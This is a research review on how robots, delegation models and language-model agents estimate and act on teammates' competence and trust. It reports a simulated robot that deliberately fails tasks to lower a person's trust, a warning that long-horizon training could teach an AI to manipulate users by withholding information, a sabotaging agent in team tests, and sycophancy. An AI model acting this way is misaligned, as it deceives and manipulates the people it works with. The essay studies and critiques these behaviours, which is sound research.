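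This is why the delegating model needs finer calibration as a person's expertise grows. People with more expertise make finer distinctions between cases, which creates more boundaries where the better choice switches between person and machine, and the delegating model has to find them all. Nalisnick and colleagues add that a model able to do this may have absorbed so much of the person's expertise that the team no longer needs the person. That doesn't always follow, since someone can know that a specialist will diagnose a lesion correctly without knowing the diagnosis. More expertise doesn't always make delegation harder, either. If the specialist were better than the machine on every type of lesion, the delegating model could send her every case.

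When a person uses information that the system doesn't see, even the finest grouping of cases may not be enough to estimate their competence well. Suppose a doctor is right 95% of the time about patients she has treated for years and 55% of the time about new ones. Half of the patients are new, but the system sees only photographs, which look the same in both groups. It can learn only that she is right 75% of the time overall, so it always uses the machine's answer, which is right 80% of the time. If it knew which patients she had treated for years, it could reach (95 + 80) / 2 = 87.5%. Training on more photographs can't close this gap, because nothing in a photograph shows whether the doctor knows the patient. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the gap disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the person or the machine is the better choice.

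One remedy is to give the system the missing information, such as by asking the doctor whether she knows the patient. Another is to get her answer on every case and combine it with the machine's, which Nalisnick and colleagues consider a more natural solution when the two have very different information. This takes more of her time. When both see the same thing, one standard method also counts the same clue twice, because it treats their answers as independent evidence. The researchers applied this method to image classifications by 145 people, and the best-calibrated machine never produced the best combined predictions. They did not test their results on delegation with real people's answers.

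### Planning around a person's trust

A robot may also need to know whether a teammate will let it work. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot clears a table that holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team gets 1 point if the robot moves a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team loses 4 points if the robot drops the can and 9 if it drops the glass, but nothing if it drops a bottle. If the person steps in, the team gets 0.

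The researchers represent this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for planning a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot keeps a probability for each level and updates them based on whether the person steps in and how each attempt turns out. The researchers used data from 222 online participants to predict how trust changes and how it affects people's behavior.

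In the model, the chance that a person lets the robot continue depends on how likely they think it is to succeed, b:

chance of letting it continue = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure

Someone who gives the robot a 60% chance of success with any object lets it move a bottle about 65% of the time and the glass only 14% of the time. If they give it a 90% chance, the figures become 71% and 86%, so trust matters much more for the glass than for the bottles. If the robot always succeeds, reaching for the glass earns an average of 3 × 0.14 = 0.4 points at the lower level of trust and 2.6 points at the higher one. It therefore makes sense for the robot to build trust by moving the bottles first.

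The planner did this in two experiments in which the robot never failed. The comparison robot ignored trust and reached for the most valuable objects first. Among 201 online participants, people who worked with the trust-aware robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Among 20 participants who worked with a real robot, those with the trust-aware version never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot earned significantly more points in both experiments.

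These gains show that the order of the tasks matters, but not that the robot needs to estimate trust. A robot that always started with the safest object might have done just as well, but Chen and colleagues did not test one. Their model of people's behavior also fit the data only slightly better with trust than without it (a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4), even though the version with trust had more parameters to adjust.

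Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time and can choose to fail on purpose. It reaches for the can first to gauge how much the person trusts it. If the person doesn't step in, the robot estimates that their trust is too high and deliberately fails to move the bottles, so that the person will step in when it reaches for the glass. On average, this plan lost 1.36 points, compared with 1.65 for a plan designed to maximize trust.

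This result is a good argument against always trying to increase trust, but deliberate failure is a poor way to calibrate it. The person rightly learns to expect less of the robot with the glass, but also expects less of it with the bottles, which it can move without trouble. The model doesn't capture this harm because it represents trust as a single number for the whole robot. Someone who discovered that the robot had failed on purpose would also have reason to doubt its other failures and successes. Chen and colleagues point out that their robot arm couldn't talk. A robot that can talk should warn the person about the glass instead.

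### Calibration in both directions

Chen and colleagues' robot estimates the person's trust but doesn't account for whether the person might drop the glass. Ali and colleagues' robot estimates the person's capabilities but not whether they will accept the task. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people and machines should both keep adjusting their beliefs, attitudes and behavior toward each other.

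Teammates calibrate their trust passively when each predicts how trustworthy the other is, decides how much to rely on them, and corrects the prediction after seeing what happens. They can also calibrate it actively by trying to influence this process, for instance by lowering a partner's expectations before a difficult task. Both kinds of calibration depend on what de Visser and colleagues call relationship equity, a running balance of how much each member has helped and burdened the other. A robot that has often helped a coworker might therefore lose less of their goodwill after a mistake.

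De Visser and colleagues support the proposal with studies of people's trust in machines, so they have yet to test how a machine would judge people. In one study, people supervised four drones. Those who learned that one drone was right only 70% of the time checked the other three, which were always right, more often than people who knew that all four were reliable. This suggests that a machine should not keep a single score for each person, because it would make the same kind of mistake by trusting someone less with paperwork after they had dropped a box.

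Two teammates who adapt to each other can also lose trust in each other. One of the propositions accompanying Centeio Jorge's dissertation, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), is that a machine's trust in a person affects that person's trust in the machine. For example, a robot might stop giving a worker heavy boxes after one unlucky failure. The worker might then conclude that the robot is a bad judge and start ignoring its assignments. If the robot treats this as further evidence that the worker is unreliable, it will give them even less to do. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to run experiments in which both sides adapt, rather than study each side separately.

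### Few observations, fatigue and intentions

An AI can have a record of millions of answers, but a machine may see a person do a given kind of task only a few times. If a worker has succeeded with 8 of 10 heavy boxes, the counting rule puts their success rate at 75%, but the 95% interval runs from 48% to 94%. The machine would need 500 observations to get estimates even this precise for ten people on five kinds of task. Ali and colleagues suggest starting with a better initial estimate. The machine could base one on people's job titles or training, as surgeons do with an anesthetist they have never met, but it would be wrong about anyone who is unusual for their job.

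People's abilities also change. Ali and colleagues assume that a person's capabilities stay the same, but they plan to add learning and a separate measure of capacity, which would cover fatigue and workload. For example, a worker with a lifting capability of 0.8 who is at 75% capacity would have 0.6 available. Capacity needs its own measure because a tired person recovers. If the robot treats failures at the end of a shift as evidence of low capability, its estimate will be too low the next morning. Discounting old results helps people keep up with an AI's updates, but it wouldn't solve this problem because it gives the most weight to the most recent failures.

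Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, include both kinds of change in a model of a military planning team. In their model, a person's expertise grows with feedback from the AI and shrinks with mental workload. Treating workload as a loss of expertise blurs the distinction that Ali and colleagues want to make, and Maathuis and Cools tested the model only by simulating a hypothetical operation. Brain-activity sensors might help a machine recognize an overloaded teammate, but their signals are hard to interpret.

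Centeio Jorge also proposes that a person's trustworthiness depends on how critical a task is and how long it takes. Someone who puts off a dull two-hour inventory may respond immediately to an alarm, so their record on one task is weak evidence of how they will handle the other.

Intentions are harder to estimate than skill because the machine sees what a person did but often not why. A nurse who ignores a robot's request may be helping a patient the robot hasn't noticed. Hunt and colleagues propose judging integrity by a person's actions, but this works only if the machine knows enough about the situation. They accept that robots can share a team's goals and follow codified principles, but doubt that anyone can codify social values well enough for a machine to judge people by them. That is a good reason to let a machine's estimate of integrity affect only small decisions, such as whether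 to send a reminder.

### Objections to being scored

People may object to a machine that rates them even if its ratings are accurate. A score meant for dividing up boxes could later influence decisions about pay or dismissal. A low score can also be self-fulfilling, because someone who no longer gets difficult tasks has no chance to practice them. And people who know a machine is rating them may avoid hard tasks to protect their scores, which would make the scores less informative.

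How people feel about an assignment could affect the rest of their work with the machine. *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction* proposes that trust influences whether people accept how a system divides the work. It also points out that people may not distinguish the robot beside them from the software that assigns the tasks. A worker who resents the software's decisions might then trust the robot less, even if the robot does its own job well.

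One argument for such ratings is that colleagues and managers already judge one another, often from first impressions and seldom in a form that anyone can check. A written estimate is easier to correct if the person being rated can see it. The ratings may also have practical benefits. Ali and colleagues cite a study in which work took 10% less time when a robot assigned the tasks than when a person did.

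Ali and colleagues and Baber and colleagues would both let team members negotiate who does what. Baber and colleagues compare the result to a contract between the member who does a job and the members it affects. Negotiation would address part of the objection and could also improve the machine's decisions. For example, a doctor might claim a case because she has treated the patient for years, which a delegating model can't learn from a photograph. She may misjudge how much that helps, but the machine can record how often such claims turn out well.

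## How well language-model agents judge and use their teammates' competence

The robots and delegating models in the previous section use formulas that researchers wrote for judging people. An AI teammate built on a language model usually has no such formula, so it has to judge its teammates using what it learned in training and the text available to it.

### What a language model starts with

In the standard method, developers train a language model on a large body of text and then on people's preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers adjust the language model until its outputs score well. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen and colleagues write the goal of this second stage as

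maximize the average of r(x, y)

Here x is the input, y is the model's output and r is the predicted preference. The formula scores one output at a time, with no term for the user's competence or for anything that happened earlier between the user and the AI. Chen and colleagues would instead score the whole collaboration:

maximize the average of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Each r now depends on the situation at that step, what the person and the AI do, and everything that has happened so far.

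Suppose an AI writes a database fix that contains a hidden error half the time, and an error later subtracts 10 points. Users give 8 points to a reply that just delivers the fix and 6 points to one that asks them to check it first. If developers score each reply on its own, just delivering the fix always scores higher. Over the whole collaboration, it averages only 8 − 5 = 3 points, while asking for a check averages 6 points if the user would catch the error and 6 − 5 = 1 point if they would not. The AI therefore needs to estimate the user's competence to choose well, but it is rewarded for doing so only if developers score the whole collaboration.

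This argument shows only what training fails to reward. A model may still have learned to judge competence from text in which people judge each other. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge a risk in their own goal, since an AI rewarded for long-run results might learn to manipulate users, for example by withholding information.

A language model also starts with no record of its teammates, and so lacks the first capacity a team member needs, unless developers add a memory, such as notes that the system inserts into later conversations. Without one, it can use only what a teammate did earlier in the same conversation.

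### Checking a partner with and without memory

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, used a four-agent game to measure what memory adds. Each agent knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escapes if one agent volunteers a password made up of all four answers. For the other puzzles, an agent sees only which teammates have endorsed an answer. Each agent starts with four coins and can spend one to see a puzzle and solve it itself. A wrong password eliminates the agent that volunteered it, but if nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins.

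Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that determined when it was right. Because some models check a lot regardless of who their partners are, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. There were at least 50 games per model without memory, but only five series of games with memory in which D was always right.

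| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with memory and a reliable D | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | −73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | −58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | −85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | −76% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | −8% |

The four larger models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking hardly changed, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the drop for GPT-5.4-mini is statistically significant.

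These figures cover checks on all teammates. Without memory, only 7% of GPT-5.1's checks were on D's puzzle, so most of the checks it later dropped were on the other agents. Those agents were probably reliable too, so checking them less was sensible, but it doesn't show that the model had a separate estimate of each teammate's reliability.

The games with failures are better evidence of that. Chen ran ten series of 11 games for each pattern of failures. When D was wrong in only the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D in later games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28% at D, up from 3% without memory. For the two Claude models, the share stayed at about a quarter, roughly what D would get if they checked all teammates equally. Compared with games in which D was reliable, Opus checked the whole team more, and Sonnet checked the same amount.

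Two failures in a row at the start had a stronger effect than one in the first game and one in the fifth. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after adjacent failures and 24% after separated ones, while Opus aimed 53% and 37%. The counting rule from the section on human teams would give D similar accuracy estimates in both cases, averaging 58% with adjacent failures and 61% with separated ones over the games in which D was right.

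Chen suggests that agents carry forward a compressed story about each partner, and that two failures in a row lead them to see that partner as unreliable. This is plausible because the memory in these experiments was a running summary. But agents get no direct feedback that D was wrong. They have to infer it from conflicting endorsements or a fatal password, which may be easier when D fails twice in a row. Timing also seems to matter. When D's two consecutive failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus used only 27% of its checks on D, although that average includes the three games before the first failure.

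GPT-5.1 earned the most coins under every pattern of failures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the fewest. In the games with failures, 99% of the Flash agents that died did so because nobody had volunteered. Chen links higher scores to forming trust, but a model can also do well by checking little from the start. GPT-5.4-mini adjusted much less than the Claude models but earned at least as much as either of them when D was reliable.

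### From a record to a better answer

Small models may ignore the record of their teammates' past answers. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models with about 3 billion parameters the answers of two other agents, one always right and one always wrong, along with five earlier questions and both agents' answers to them. They trained the models by rewarding correct final answers. One of these models, Qwen 2.5, scored 86.5% on both a mathematics test and a programming test when it could also read the other agents' reasoning.

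The researchers then swapped the two agents on the final question, so that the one with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but Qwen still got 81% right in mathematics and 89% in programming. When both agents were wrong, its accuracy fell to 49% and 32%. Qwen had learned to use the agents' answers but made little use of their track records, so rewarding good results was not enough to teach it to do so.

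Large models are much better at reading such a record. Zhou and colleagues report that these models identified the most reliable of four agents more than 85% of the time. It also helped to have the model write a profile of each agent from the record before seeing the new question. In a test where one agent was always right and three gave wrong answers, GPT-5.2 answered 92.5% of difficult science questions correctly without the record and 97.5% with this method. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 90% to 100%. The test had only 40 questions, so these gains amount to two and four questions.

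Relying on a partner's record reduces accuracy when a good partner makes a mistake. With this method, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40 points when the most reliable agent was suddenly wrong. The model could identify which agent was usually right but had trouble recognizing when that agent was wrong.

A record can also improve an agent's choice of whom to ask without improving its answers. Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, gave each of six agents one passage of text and split the evidence for each question between two of them. A separate algorithm chose whom each agent consulted and learned from the quality of the agent's revised answer. When the algorithm kept its records from 40 earlier questions, agents consulted other holders of evidence 4.9 percentage points more often with one model, and 4.1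 with another, than when it started afresh.

The quality of the final answers, measured by word overlap with the correct answers, changed by −1.3 points with the first model and +0.2 with the second. Both changes could be due to chance, and with 12 paired runs per model, the study could have missed a small gain. A large gain was unlikely because the records redirected only about one consultation in 20.

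Developers can also build a memory that stores separate estimates of an agent's competence for each type of task. *Σ-Mem* (2026) describes one that records how reliable each agent is on different kinds of work. The system in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) has a component called transactive memory, which stores profiles of what each agent can do. Both systems store outside the language model much of what a human team member would have to remember.

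### Deciding when to check

A model that updates its opinion of a partner in the right direction may still make poor decisions with it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested this with 324 scenarios, each requiring three successive decisions, such as whether to delegate a task, check the result or help the partner improve. The instructions state how reliable the partner might be and what everything costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

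GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 managed only 62.3%, although it responded to evidence. In 36 pairs of situations that differed in the partner's history or in how the partner worked, it always changed or kept its choice as it should have, but it made the best choice in both situations in only 86% of the pairs. In one case, it chose a contract with performance incentives after a partner had succeeded, when the basic contract was enough. After a failure, it paid for a guarantee when the incentives would have been enough.

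Some models also paid to test a partner when the test was not worth the cost. A test is worthwhile only if the result could change a later decision and the expected improvement exceeds the cost. Of 32 scenarios where it was best not to test, Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one of these scenarios, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet every model except GPT-5.6 Sol paid for it.

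Models could also fail to account for what they would learn by working with a teammate. In another scenario, an agent planning a route can either rely on one adviser or reserve the routes suggested by two. Reserving both has a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 against 1.860), but shows only whether at least one of the routes worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which helps with later choices, and has a lower expected cost over all three steps (8.681 against 9.282). Across 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, GPT-5.6 Sol made the better long-term choice every time, Sonnet 5 once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never.

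In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet 5 always paid for a useful audit but always missed the chance to learn something similar by dividing the work differently, so its failures were not simply due to undervaluing information. In a smaller set of scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign to the partner's reliability. With these, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, so having the right probabilities was not enough to fix its decisions.

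These are good results for the best late-2026 model, but the scenarios leave out much of what makes judging a teammate difficult. Each one includes a description of how the partner behaves, so the model doesn't have to work that out itself. Each model also ran each scenario only once. The benchmark is best read as a test of whether a model can act sensibly on evidence about a partner once it knows what the evidence means.

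### Finding and using an expert

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents defer to a more competent teammate by putting four agents in a team with no assigned roles. Each agent first answers alone. The agents then share their answers, discuss the problem for four rounds, speaking in random order, and answer again. The majority answer becomes the team's answer.

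The researchers separately measured how much trouble a team has finding its expert and how much it has using that expert. The first measure, the identification gap, is how much better the team does when it knows who the expert is. The second, the leveraging gap, is how far a team that knows this still falls short of the expert working alone.

One set of tasks came from research on human groups. In two survival exercises, agents rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. In the third, they rank four candidates for student president, and the information they all have points to the wrong candidate. The next table shows the error when one agent receives all the expert information. For the survival exercises, the error is the sum of each item's distance from its correct rank.

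| Task | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Expert alone | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 25.1 | 25.4 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 21.4 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

On the moon task, the identification gap was about zero and the leveraging gap was about 10. Discussion alone does not explain the loss, because a team of four experts did about as well as one expert. Naming the expert helped more in the election task. When the researchers split the expert information among the agents in that task, telling everyone who knew about which candidate reduced the team's error from 5.0 to 3.8. Naming experts similarly helped people with a murder mystery.

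The transcripts suggest that agents compromised when they should have deferred to the expert. In one discussion of the moon task, the expert explained why a portable heater should not move up the list, and a teammate then proposed eighth place as a middle ground. On the moon and election tasks, teams did worse the more their members proposed compromises (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 with the shortfall) and better the more they deferred (−0.44 and −0.68). The correlations were weaker on the sea task. They don't establish that compromising hurt performance, since discussions that were already going badly might have produced more compromises.

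The instructions had told agents to start from the expert's ranking and avoid averaging. An automated search for better instructions produced a version that told agents to copy the expert exactly. This reduced the error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6. The agents on these tasks ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are small and now old, so the results are weak evidence of how persistently current models would compromise.

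Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five AI benchmarks. In the table below, "Perfect choice" means using an agent that got the question right whenever there was one.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
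| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The researchers report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of perfect choice. This range is for teams that were not told which member was the expert. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the shortfall is (47.5 − 28) / 47.5 = 41.1%. In their conclusion, the researchers apply the range to teams that were told, but the figures in the table don't support that. Those teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, and their largest shortfall from perfect choice was about 24%.

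Naming the expert also closed more than half of the gap on three of the five benchmarks. On these questions, unlike in the survival exercises, finding the expert was at least as much of a problem as using their expertise.

But the team would never have this information in practice, because the expert changed from question to question and the researchers chose it by checking which agents had the right answer. Without that help, teams roughly matched their best member on four benchmarks and scored about ten points below that member on the fifth. Matching the best member still takes some ability to recognize good answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a majority vote without discussion got 14% right, half the team's score.

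On the three tasks from human research, the shortfall grew as team size increased from two to four to eight agents, even when the expert was named. In another experiment, on the two survival exercises, the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the others. The teams' results barely suffered. The researchers suggest that the tendency to compromise dilutes bad advice as well as good. The majority vote may also be part of the reason, since one saboteur has only one vote.

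Taken together with Chen's experiment, these results suggest that memory can make up for much of a language model's failure to update, but that deference remains weak. However, the tasks differ. In Chen's game, an agent starts with no answer to a teammate's puzzle and can rely on the teammate by not checking, whereas in the survival exercises each agent has already made its own ranking and has to give it up to defer. The models that adjusted best in Chen's game are also much newer than those in the survival exercises. A fairer comparison would give the same model a record of each teammate and then test whether it abandons its own answer when a more competent teammate disagrees.

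### Estimating what a person knows

A model rarely has a record of a human user's right and wrong answers, so it usually has to infer the user's competence from what they write. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that models, like humans, clearly distinguished people described as competent from those described as incompetent and usually treated the competent ones more favorably, for example by approving larger loans. The models also separated competence, benevolence and integrity more than humans, who tended to merge them into one general impression.

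That is encouraging evidence that models can consider intentions, but most of the information they needed was already in the descriptions. Chu and Huang cite research in which models took a speaker's motives into account in controlled tasks but did so less consistently with realistic advertising.

Inferring competence from ordinary messages is harder. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, had seven models from 2024 and 2025 read a company's messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, and estimate what 27 people knew. The participants rated their own skills from 0 to 100. The best model's estimates (Gemini 2.5 Flash) differed from these ratings by an average of 21 points, and the worst model's (GPT-4o) by 33. Beyond a small number of messages, adding more did not clearly improve the estimates.

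For comparison, if people's ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, always guessing 50 would be off by 25 points on average. The study did not report how well such a guess would have done on the actual ratings. The ratings also measure how much people think they know, which may differ from what they can do. The models were told to rate a skill as unknown if there was too little evidence, so someone who seldom wrote about their work could appear to know little.

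Testing what people know gives a better standard. *RecQuest* (2025) compares models' estimates of how much users know about a subject with the users' scores on a questionnaire. In one version, the model updates its estimate after every message but can never lower it. This keeps the estimate stable, but a user who uses a technical term correctly and then reveals a basic misunderstanding keeps the higher rating.

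Other systems look for more evidence of a user's expertise. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) has a model ask the user questions before it estimates their level. *ExPerT* (2026) uses the way people type as well as the text of their questions. Both then adapt the answer to the estimated level, which can make it easier to follow. A teammate would also use the estimate to decide which tasks to hand over and how seriously to take the person's disagreement.

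### Agreeableness and deference

An AI should defer to a user who is more likely to be right, just as a person should accept an AI's answer when the AI is more likely to be right. If the AI is right 80% of the time on a type of yes-or-no question, it should keep its answer when a user who is right 70% of the time disagrees, but switch to the answer of a user who is right 90% of the time.

Many language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, a behavior called sycophancy. This could interfere with judging competence, because a model that agrees with everyone treats experts and beginners alike.

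In tests by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, 2026), four recent models used information about a source's competence when they had it. The models were Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each test added a claim for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that the model had answered correctly. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt said that the claim's source had been more accurate on earlier questions. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

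The models followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. But they followed it about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer as when told that the user would see it. If they had been agreeing just to please the user, they should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer.

The researchers then included questions that the models had initially got wrong, so that half of the suggestions were correct. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions and 98% of those from credible sources. Opus 5 adopted only 21% and 27%. Opus is better at resisting users' suggestions, but it also rejects most suggestions from sources it has reason to believe, and it distinguishes less between users and credible sources than Sonnet does.

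Attempts to make models less sycophantic had a similar side effect. Models instructed to resist users' opinions also became less willing to accept credible corrections. In two small open models, the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that supported sycophancy. The models then gave way to users less often, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from experts and reference works, while their general abilities stayed about the same. At least in these models, giving way to users and accepting correct answers seem to rely on some of the same mechanisms.

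Users can also exploit a model's deference to experts by claiming to be one. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) cites a finding that models adopt wrong answers from self-declared experts more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. It makes sense to defer more when one's own answer is less certain, but users can claim expertise they don't have. A record of how often the user had been right about international law would be better evidence, but someone would have to have kept one.
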